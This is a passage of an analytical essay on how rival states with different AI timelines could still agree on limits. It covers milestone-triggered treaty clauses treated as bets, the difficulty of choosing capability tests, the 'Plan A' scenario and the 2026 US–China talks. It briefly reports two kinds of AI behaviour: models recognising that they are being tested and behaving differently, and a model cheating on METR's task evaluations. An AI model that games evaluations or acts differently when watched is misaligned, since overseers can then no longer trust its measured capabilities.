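A joint panel would therefore need access to unreleased models and would have to choose the tests before anyone saw the answers. B's experts could help write the questions and watch the tests run without seeing how A's companies built the models. Even so, models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, and the panel would keep needing harder tests, as Britain's AI Security Institute already does.

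Forecasts with dates would also help if someone checked them against the results. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that experts gave AI an even chance of answering 75 percent of undergraduate-level problems on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by 2030. In July the UN panel put the best FrontierMath score at 88 percent. The two figures may not refer to the same set of problems, but if they do, the experts' date was years too late, and this was clear within five months. Bengio and colleagues also write that events since the 2025 edition have been largely consistent with the rapid trajectories it described. That is a much weaker test, because an assessment with several trajectories will usually include one that fits.

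Scoring forecasts can give a sceptical government evidence about whose judgement to trust. Suppose state A's experts give a 70 percent chance to some result within a year and state B's give 20 percent. B's leaders think there is a 10 percent chance that A's experts understand AI progress better than their own. If the result arrives, they should raise that to 28 percent. If three such results arrive, they should raise it to 83 percent, which is more than any single report could plausibly achieve. If the first fails to arrive, they should lower it to 4 percent. The method works only if the forecasts are independent of one another, and three years of scoring may be too slow if A is right. It also doesn't test whether any level of AI is decisive, unless the forecasts cover effects on armies and economies as well as test scores.

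The results also have to reach decision-makers through people they trust. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities understand advanced AI but governments make the decisions. Haas's ozone experts got around this problem by working inside the governments they wanted to persuade. That suggests A and B would do better with two national teams that examine the same models separately and then publish where they differ than with one international panel whose members speak only for themselves. B's leaders would hear the findings from their own officials, and A's leaders couldn't dismiss the work as a UN project. Either government could still fill its team with people who tell it what it already thinks, but publishing the reasons for each disagreement would make that easier to spot. If both sides agreed before the first test on how to add new data,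 neither would have grounds to call the question closed.

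## Agreements triggered by milestones, as bets between states

Two national teams could examine the same models for years and still disagree, with state A putting the chance that advanced AI arrives soon at 80 percent and state B putting it at 10. Negotiators who expect this can stop arguing about the date and use a milestone clause, under which a treaty's limits take effect only when the parties observe a stated AI capability or event. Both states can then sign, because A's leaders expect the limits to apply soon and B's leaders expect them to remain inactive.

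### How opposite forecasts can produce a deal

Companies often make agreements like this, for example when a board ties the chief executive's pay to the share price. Bazerman and Gillespie (1999), in *Betting on the Future*, call them contingent contracts. The parties leave some terms open until an uncertain event settles them, so neither has to accept the other's forecast.

A negotiation exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare shows how two sides can gain from having different forecasts. Jessie is negotiating pay with a team called the Sharks. Jessie thinks the team has a 60 percent chance of winning the title, while the Sharks think it has a 10 percent chance. If they agree to the exercise's maximum title bonus of $10 million, Jessie expects to gain $6 million on average and the Sharks expect it to cost them $1 million. Lax and Sebenius argue more generally in *Manager as Negotiator* that negotiators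 can build deals out of their differences, including differences in forecasts.

A and B disagree even more than Jessie and the Sharks do. If B promises A a dollar payable only when decisive AI arrives within the term, A values the promise at 80 cents, while B expects it to cost 10 cents.

### Limits that wait for the milestone

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that under limits on AI each state loses 10, and gains 30 if decisive AI is near and nothing otherwise. State A thinks the probability that decisive AI is near is 0.8, and state B thinks it is 0.1. If the limits take effect at signing, A values the treaty at 0.8 × 30 − 10 = +14 and B values it at 0.1 × 30 − 10 = −7, so B refuses. If the limits take effect only once a milestone shows that decisive AI is near, each state loses the 10 only if it also gains the 30. A then values the treaty at 0.8 × 20 =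 +16 and B at 0.1 × 20 = +2, so both sign.

A also does better under the second treaty, because it too avoids limits that turn out to be unnecessary. Both states gain 20 if the milestone occurs and neither loses anything if it doesn't, so this isn't strictly a bet. The clause works because the two governments agree about what they should do if decisive AI is near and disagree only about whether it is. If A expected to gain more from winning a race than it would lose in one, they would not agree on what to do.

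In that case the parties would need a real bet, with payments that go one way if the milestone occurs and the other way if it doesn't. In the original two-state example, no single division satisfied both states unless their combined racing costs exceeded 0.14. Suppose the treaty gives A 0.7 if the milestone occurs and 0.5 if it doesn't, with the remainder going to B. A values its share at 0.66 and B values its share at 0.48. These are the same amounts each expects from a race, so any saving from not racing leaves both better off.

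Such a bet is hard to settle if both states hold back, because decisive AI may then never arrive, and nobody can observe whether it would have arrived without restraint. The payments would have to depend on an earlier sign that appears even under restraint, such as how much AI speeds up research at the permitted scale.

Payments can also expose a bluff. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen*, advises that a party whose promises are truthful should be happy to take such a bet. Suppose A offers to pay B 5 if the milestone hasn't occurred by the end of the term, in return for 10 if it has. If B is as sceptical as it claims, it expects to gain 3.5 and accepts. If B secretly shares A's estimate, it expects to lose 7 and has to find an excuse to refuse. The offer also tests A, which would expect to lose 3.5 if it privately put the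 chance at 10 percent. Limits that wait for a milestone don't expose a bluff, because honest and bluffing governments would both sign. Refusing the bet doesn't prove that B is bluffing, as B may doubt that A would pay.

Diplomats may still be slow to propose such terms. *It's a Bet!* reports that negotiators are less likely to build contingent agreements when their concern for the relationship and their accountability for the result are out of balance. Officials who bargain with a rival power are fully accountable to their own government but may care little about the relationship. Those on the losing side of the bet would have to explain why their country owed its rival money.

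### Too late, or too early

The illustration assumes that the milestone arrives in time. Suppose that if decisive AI is near, there is a chance m that the trigger comes too late, in which case both states bear the burden of the limits and gain nothing. The treaty is then worth 16 − 24m to A and 2 − 3m to B. If A puts m above about 8 percent, it prefers the treaty that binds immediately, which B won't sign. But both states still prefer the milestone treaty to no treaty as long as m is below two thirds.

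A's negotiators will therefore ask for an earlier, more sensitive milestone, which might also be reached when decisive AI isn't near. If the chance of such a false alarm is f, the treaty is worth 16 − 2f to A and 2 − 9f to B. False alarms hardly matter to A, but B will refuse the treaty if it thinks the chance of one is above about 22 percent.

| Treaty | Worth to A (80%) | Worth to B (10%) |
|---|---|---|
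| Limits bind from signature | +14 | −7 |
| Limits bind at a perfect milestone | +16 | +2 |
| Milestone comes too late one time in four | +10 | +1.25 |
| Milestone gives a false alarm one time in four | +15.5 | −0.25 |

Most of the bargaining over a milestone clause would probably be about the trade-off between late triggers and false alarms. A fears a late trigger because it thinks decisive AI is likely, and B fears a false alarm because it thinks decisive AI is unlikely. The clause was supposed to make this difference in beliefs harmless, but it would still lead A and B to disagree about where to set the trigger. That disagreement is milder, because many triggers leave both sides better off than no treaty.

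Another possible trigger is evidence that a rival is about to deploy advanced AI. A state that thought its rival would probably be able to do so within two years could accept it, threaten sanctions or sabotage, or negotiate over when and how the rival may use the system. An agreement might forbid deployment until the developer could show that the system was safe, and then specify its permitted uses. Medical research would be easy to agree on, while fundamental physics would be harder because it can lead to weapons. If talks opened when each side thought deployment at least 75 percent likely, A would already meet the threshold. B would first need evidence that is 27 times as likely if decisive AI is coming as if it isn't, and by then the rival might have finished building the system.

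### Hiding the milestone, and collecting from the winner

A state that reaches the milestone first may hide it. In the illustration it has no reason to, because the limits are worth 20 to it once decisive AI is near. But its leaders' priorities might have changed by then. A government that signed because it feared a race could decide it would rather win once it was months ahead. Outsiders might not notice an Automated Coder, so a clause tied to that milestone would rely on the leading state to report it, and that state would have the most to gain from hiding it.

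Inspectors would have to start work before the limits take effect to detect a hidden milestone. Both sides would therefore spend money and give up secrecy from the first day, and B gains only 2 from the treaty. If inspection reduces each side's gain by 3, B loses 1 while A still gains 13. A could pay for B's inspections, or accept inspectors in its own data centres while B admits fewer.

The last weakness is enforcement. Harvard's Program on Negotiation recommends contingent contracts partly because they are self-enforcing, since the parties don't need to reconvene when a surprise occurs. A company that refuses to pay a bonus can expect to be sued, but no court could compel a state that had just acquired decisive AI. The event that triggers the state's obligation also makes that obligation hard to enforce. A milestone clause worsens this commitment problem by requiring the state to comply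 when it is most tempted not to. The best defence is to choose a milestone well short of decisive AI, but that brings back the problem of false alarms.

### Two measurements from 2026

Suppose that the negotiators have settled all this and need only a number for the treaty. They might choose ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, and have the limits take effect when a model scores 90 percent. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard test software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. Whether the limits took effect would have depended on a choice of software that the negotiators might not have thought to specify.

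They might prefer METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. If such horizons double about every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest figures is more than a year and a half of progress. A clause triggered at 100 hours would have taken effect under only one of the three scoring rules.

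An annex could partly solve both problems by specifying the test software, who runs it and how to count cheating. But the ability to cheat on a test may itself be dangerous, so counting cheating as failure could leave out an ability the treaty was meant to cover. Developers can also train for a known test, or avoid running it. And the annex would have to cover models that nobody has built, for a decade in which today's tests will probably become too easy. Someone would need authority to replace the tests, and B would want a veto over the replacements.

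### Older treaties with triggers

Few treaties contain anything like a capability milestone. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the exit terms of agreements on nuclear, naval and biological weapons, the ozone layer and the climate. None of these agreements specifies conditions that would end the whole treaty. Most of the exit terms deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

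| Treaty | Term | Way out | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years at least | Two years' notice, no reason needed | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision | "Extraordinary events", with notice | North Korea withdrew in 2003, which many members don't recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | "Extraordinary events", with notice | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
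| START, 1991 | 15 years, extendable by five | "Extraordinary events", six months' notice | Later agreements replaced it, and the last has expired |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | None set | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States has used the clause twice |

"Extraordinary events" is a trigger of a kind, but each state decides for itself whether one has happened. The interwar naval treaties came closer to a milestone clause. The London treaty of 1930 let a signatory build beyond its limits if an outsider's new ships threatened its security. The London treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any signatory of the Washington treaty failed to accept the rule by 1 April 1937. The limit rose because Japan did not accept the rule.

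That trigger had a date, and everyone could see whether it had occurred, but Britain couldn't wait for it and had already ordered battleships with 14-inch guns. The treaty's limit on battleship size depended on what Japan was building, which Japan could hide. Early in 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Japan whether it was building ships above 35,000 tons. Japan refused to answer, and the three governments raised their limit to 45,000. The battleship *Yamato*, then under construction, would displace more than 60,000 tons, and the Japanese navy had given its 18-inch guns a false designation to conceal their size.

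The three governments treated the refusal itself as the trigger, and negotiators on AI could do the same. If a state declined to run an agreed test or to admit the people who run it, the milestone could count as reached under the treaty. However, a milestone clause on AI would tighten limits, whereas the naval clauses loosened them, and governments find it easier to let each other build more than to make each other stop.

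Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state may in some cases leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. If the treaty names the arrival of decisive AI as a milestone, a state that signed it would find it hard to claim that it did not foresee that arrival.

### A short term instead of a milestone

The parties could also sign for a few years and then decide again, which would avoid having to define the event. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos explains that states limit a treaty's term when they can't tell how the gains will fall, so that they can renegotiate once they have learned more. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits her account, since its members were to decide after 25 years whether to keep it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. A and B fit less well because they aren't both unsure, and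 each thinks the other is mistaken.

A short term can still suit them. Suppose the limits bind at once but lapse partway through the term unless the evidence by then shows that decisive AI is near. If they lapse after a fraction x of the term, the treaty is worth 16 − 2x to A and 2 − 9x to B. B accepts any x below 22 percent, or a little over two years of a ten-year agreement. Because the limits apply from the start, A avoids the danger of a late trigger, provided that two years of evidence is enough. But limits that slow progress might also delay the evidence, so A's leaders would have to worry that the limits would lapse because they had worked.

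Finke recommends five years. He starts from limits like those Scher and colleagues propose, which they set low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. He then looks for what he calls relaxation conditions, which would let the signatories raise the cap on computing power step by step. He judges each candidate by whether it tracks the real danger, whether everyone can tell when it has been met, how much freedom it leaves the signatories, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

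No candidate milestone does well on every criterion. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it is a poor guide to the danger, and developers who expect the limits to end could spend the last years preparing to advance rapidly once they do. Progress in preparedness, such as better safety research, tracks the danger best, but is harder to verify and has little precedent. A run of years without AI incidents would be easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose, and safety under the limits is weak evidence of safety without them.

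Finke's own solution is to postpone the choice. The signatories would create an organisation to propose conditions during the first five years. If they couldn't agree on its proposals by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Any signatory could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke bases the notice period on the case he worries about most, in which an outsider acquires enough chips to match the signatories and starts building, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. This notice period is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study by Koremenos and Allison Nau.

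His ranking of the four points, with accuracy first, assumes that all the signatories see AI as comparable to the nuclear danger of the 1960s. He notes that governments less convinced of the danger would care more about verification, precedent and their own freedom to act. B's leaders would therefore favour the plain time limit, while A's would want a condition tied to safety research. The five-year design would also be too burdensome for B in the illustration, since half of a ten-year term leaves it at −2.5. Because the agreement can end if the parties fail to agree on conditions, a sceptical signatory could wait for year five.

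### Plan A

*AI 2040*, the most detailed proposal of 2026, sets its stages by capability. It is a year-by-year scenario, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan A, of what the group's members think the United States and China should do. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal and in 2040 with one. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), whose post accompanies Rodriguez's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the researchers put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent.

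Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the three main dates. In 2029 the two countries agree not to race. In 2035 they pause at the level of top human experts, and in 2040 they restart. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the steps between them:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The planners estimate that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.
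2. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time and at the same rate.
3. When models match top human experts, development pauses while those models work on making AI safe.
4. The restart depends on success. If the safety problem remains unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely.

Milestones trigger the pause and the restart, and the dates are guesses about when those milestones will occur. But Plan A has no milestone clause for its own start. In the scenario, alarming events in the late 2020s convince the American government that it is losing control, and China agrees to a deal because it fears falling behind. By then, events have closed most of the gap between the two governments' timelines, so the scenario doesn't show how governments as far apart as A and B could sign an agreement.

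*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that China may not see itself as losing, since it leads in batteries, robots and electricity and trails in AI by perhaps eight months. One of the plan's writers conceded in reply that China catching up, or not realising that a gap of a few months could be fatal, would significantly undermine their argument that it would want a deal. He added that the United States would be more likely to want one in either case.

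The critic's main complaint is that Plan A has no procedure for deciding when a development is too dangerous. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents threaten each other until Xi agrees to ban it if the United States does too. The critic compares this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect missiles in flight. For AI, the equivalent signal would be a consensus among experts who are known for disagreeing. The planners replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design.

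Friedman similarly objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a common danger doesn't settle who sets the capability thresholds or who keeps the lead. Two governments that raise a ceiling together must agree on a measurement each time, and the scores for GPT-6 Astra suggest that reaching even one such agreement could take a long time.

Plan A addresses the problem of a winner too strong to be held to the bargain. If the deal collapses, Kokotajlo wants the data centres built since the deal to be destroyed, so that neither side can race with the computing power it gained in the meantime. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that a government would do this even if it could, and points out that a third country at the frontier would complicate matters. Some of that country's data centres might be within China's reach but not America's,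 so Washington would have to trust its main rival to destroy them.

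## The US–China talks of 2026 as a test

Under Plan A, Washington and Beijing would jointly run the supply of AI chips. In their 2026 talks, they got only as far as agreeing on a hotline. The talks are still a rough test of whether different timelines are what keeps states from limiting AI.

### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, where they chartered a joint Board of Trade and a Board of Investment and left AI to later talks. Both sides set out positions before those talks, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that many read as Beijing's conditions. It called for separating "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and for Washington to prove that any rules would bind American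 companies too. American officials suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Bessent ruled out a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, Trump wrote before Xi's visit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

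After the Washington summit in late September, each government published its own account. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said the leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" in almost identical sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that neither government said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other.

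On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. The headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) presents Trump's remark to NBC about safeguards as an agreement, but he was describing a shared opinion. He and Xi had not defined the safeguards, and reports differ on his exact words.

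Bessent's claim that the two leaders had agreed on human control of military decisions is just as hard to confirm. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Does its value depend on the timeline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | About "SI", next exchange by November | About "AI", next exchange in November | Hardly |
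| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Hardly |
| Guardrails | "Minimum", undefined | Coordination against AI safety risks | Unclear until somebody defines them |
| Military decisions | Humans always involved | AI always under human control, with no mention of weapons | Little |
| Limit on training, or a pause | None | None | Strongly |

The next chance is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to come, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), but on 4 December he said only that China would be represented in some way. AsiaOne expects the meeting to cover tariff cuts and the trade truce. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

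### What a mismatch of timelines predicts

If the two governments have very different AI timelines, they should agree on measures that are useful on any timeline but not on measures that are useful only if decisive AI is near. The last column of the table fits this prediction well.

Mismatched timelines explain some of the omissions less well. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress suggested an "AI red phone", a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on slowing development, a joint commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a presidential statement about losing control. The red phone is the only one of these the governments clearly adopted. Publishing research on control would require fairly little of each side and help on most timelines, so a mismatch can't explain why they left it out. Either something else got in the way or the officials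 ran out of time.

The bigger difficulty is that almost every explanation predicts a hotline and no limits. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 30 percent chance that mismatched beliefs about timelines are the main obstacle. If this outcome was 95 percent likely if they are and 90 percent likely if they are not, seeing it should raise the estimate only to 31 percent.

The explanation also works only if the two governments disagree about timelines, and neither seems to be acting on a short one. If both expect little from decisive AI and a lot from ordinary products, there is no limit on AI that would leave both better off. Trump's post may then have been a fair summary, and there would be no failed bargain to explain. But Trump is the only source for the claim about China's position, and Xi called for human control in his own public remarks in Washington.

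### Promises that a state would later want to break

Bessent's reason for ruling out a pause was that China wouldn't keep to one. A deal can fail this way when both sides have the same timeline. Fearon's 1995 article treats commitment problems as a separate explanation for war, alongside private information. Two states may know everything about each other and see a settlement that both prefer to fighting, yet be unable to rely on it, because one will later gain by breaking it and no authority stands above them to stop it. He describes three situations in which this happens:

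- **First strikes.** If attacking first brings a large enough advantage, each side has reason to break a settlement before the other does.
- **Shifts in power.** A state that is growing stronger can't bind itself not to demand more later, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance.
- **Concessions that bring power.** In 1939 Stalin demanded some small Finnish islands to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because he could have used a stronger position to demand more.

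AI raises all three, because the thing the states would be dividing is itself a source of future power.

The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006 that the underlying trouble is a shift in power so large and fast that the rising state can't compensate its rival in time. Suppose the stakes are spread evenly over a ten-year term. B can act now, perhaps by sabotaging A's data centres, and end up with 0.4 of the stakes after its losses. If it waits, A's new systems will leave it only 0.3 of whatever remains. A can't credibly promise to be generous once it is stronger, so the most it can offer is everything that falls due before the shift:

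- If the shift comes after one year, B gets 0.1 and then 0.3 of the remaining 0.9, which makes 0.37. B acts now.
- If the shift comes after three years, B gets 0.3 and then 0.3 of the remaining 0.7, which makes 0.51. B waits.

The break-even point is about 17 months. A short timeline means expecting the shift to come early, so it makes this problem worse even when both governments share that timeline.

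A short timeline also makes cheating on a pause more tempting. Suppose a pause gives each state a payoff of 0.5. A state that cheats undetected gets 0.9 if decisive AI arrives during the pause and 0.5 if it doesn't. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the two states race as equals and each gets 0.4 after costs. A government that puts the chance of decisive AI at 80 percent expects 0.82 from undetected cheating, so it will comply only if inspectors would catch it at least 76 percent of the time. A government that puts the chance at 10 percent expects 0.54, so a 29 percent chance of getting caught is enough to make it comply.

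So B would be easy to deter and A would not. B's leaders could work this out if they believe A's forecast is sincere. But by their own forecast, they would lose only 0.04 on average if A cheated successfully, so they would see little point in paying for inspectors good enough to prevent it. The gap between the two governments' timelines makes them disagree about how much inspection is worth buying, though the timelines don't cause the commitment problem here.

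### How long a pause could last

The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models how long a follower that secretly breaks a pause would take to catch up with the leader. In his model, the leader pauses while six months ahead. Learning from the leader supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, and its own research supplies the rest. Because there is less left to learn as the gap closes, a follower that secretly continues needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

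The time a cheating follower needs to catch up shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips while their models stay frozen. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating in month 12 draws level in 8.6 months, and one that starts in month 24 does so in 5.7, although the visible gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed.

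Less time to react means that inspectors have to find violations faster. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from a joint pause, 3.2 from a breakout that the rival doesn't answer, and 1.0 from an open race. Complying is therefore worth 1.5 more than a race, and a successful breakout 2.2 more. A country complies if its chance of escaping detection is no higher than 1.5 / 2.2, or 68 percent. When inspectors find a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, and the rival has w months to respond, the chance of escape is e<sup>−mw</sup>, so deterrence requires

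m ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w, which is about 0.383 / w.

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost as a share of the gain from cooperating | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 57% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 80% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 97% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 120% | No |

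The pause can hold until month 18.9. If the cost of monitoring halves, it can hold until month 31.8, and if the cost doubles, the pause can't start. If the agreement also commits both countries to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, the pause can hold until month 25.5. A pause is harder to sustain between closer rivals. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

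Gan calls these inputs illustrative, so the exact months deserve little weight. Some of his assumptions make a pause look easier than it would be. Even at the point where he considers a country deterred, it would get away with cheating 68 percent of the time, which a government that fears decisive AI would hardly accept. His monitoring costs also leave out the risk that inspectors might take secrets home. Another assumption makes a pause look harder. He treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, but in his own calibration the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. If only reaching that milestone first is decisive, the follower's breakout doesn't succeed.

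A more dangerous race can also make a pause harder to enforce. Gan's underlying scenario gives a race an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating until about six months of safety research had made racing less deadly. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

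In the model, the pause breaks down even though both governments know the payoffs and hold the same beliefs. For the 2026 talks, this means the absence of limits doesn't require any disagreement about timelines.

### Politics, industry and the price of a deal

Domestic politics also favours modest measures. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both leaders might want something easy that showed results. He thought a farm deal could help Trump at home after the Republicans' midterm losses. A limit on AI training would also bind American companies, so Trump, who opposes binding rules at home, would have to accept them by treaty.

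Industry pressure explains the US government's inaction on Chinese models better than it explains the absence of a limit. The Trump administration considered action against Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but took none after American technology companies pushed back, according to the Center for American Progress. However, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to support international efforts to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The companies that a limit would restrict most were therefore asking for more than their government tried to get.

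The two governments may also want restraint on incompatible terms. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. A limit set at today's level would preserve that lead, so Beijing has reason to ask for chips in return. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told the Global Times (2026) that Washington needed to take concrete steps to undo the friction from the chip rule. According to Fearon's 1998 article, the longer an agreement will last, the more its terms matter and the more reason each side has to hold out for better ones. Such a quarrel could therefore last for years even between governments with identical timelines.

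### What would tell the explanations apart

| Why there are no limits | What this explanation predicts | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Different timelines | One government proposes a limit, and the other calls the danger remote but might accept a limit tied to a milestone | None |
| Neither government wants limits | Neither proposes one or names a price for accepting one | Trump's post before the September summit |
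| Commitment problems | Both accept a limit in principle and argue about inspection | Bessent's remark that China wouldn't pause |
| Domestic politics and industry | Policy changes after an election or a resignation, without new evidence about AI | None so far |
| Division of the gains | Both accept a limit in principle and argue about chips and whose companies it binds | CCTV's conditions and the dispute over chips |

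The evidence in the last column is thin because neither government has publicly proposed a limit that the other could accept, reject or bargain over. Bessent's remark may be as much an excuse as a reason, and CCTV's conditions applied to talks in general.

The understanding about military decisions is slightly more useful. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check it. If fear of cheating were the main obstacle, the two leaders should have avoided a promise that nobody can verify. If mismatched timelines were the main obstacle, they could easily make such a promise, since keeping humans in charge of weapons is sensible whether or not decisive AI is near. But an unwritten promise is easy to make and to break, so it is weak evidence about what would stop them from signing a more demanding agreement.

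A better test would be a measure that is easy to check but whose value depends on the AI timeline. A joint cap on the size of new data centres comes close, because satellites can photograph large building sites, though not what the chips inside are doing. If both governments rejected the cap, difficulty of inspection would be an unlikely reason. If one rejected it because it saw no danger that justified a cap, while the other pressed for it, that would be direct evidence of mismatched beliefs. Nothing in either government's published accounts of the 2026 summits suggests that anyone proposed such a cap.
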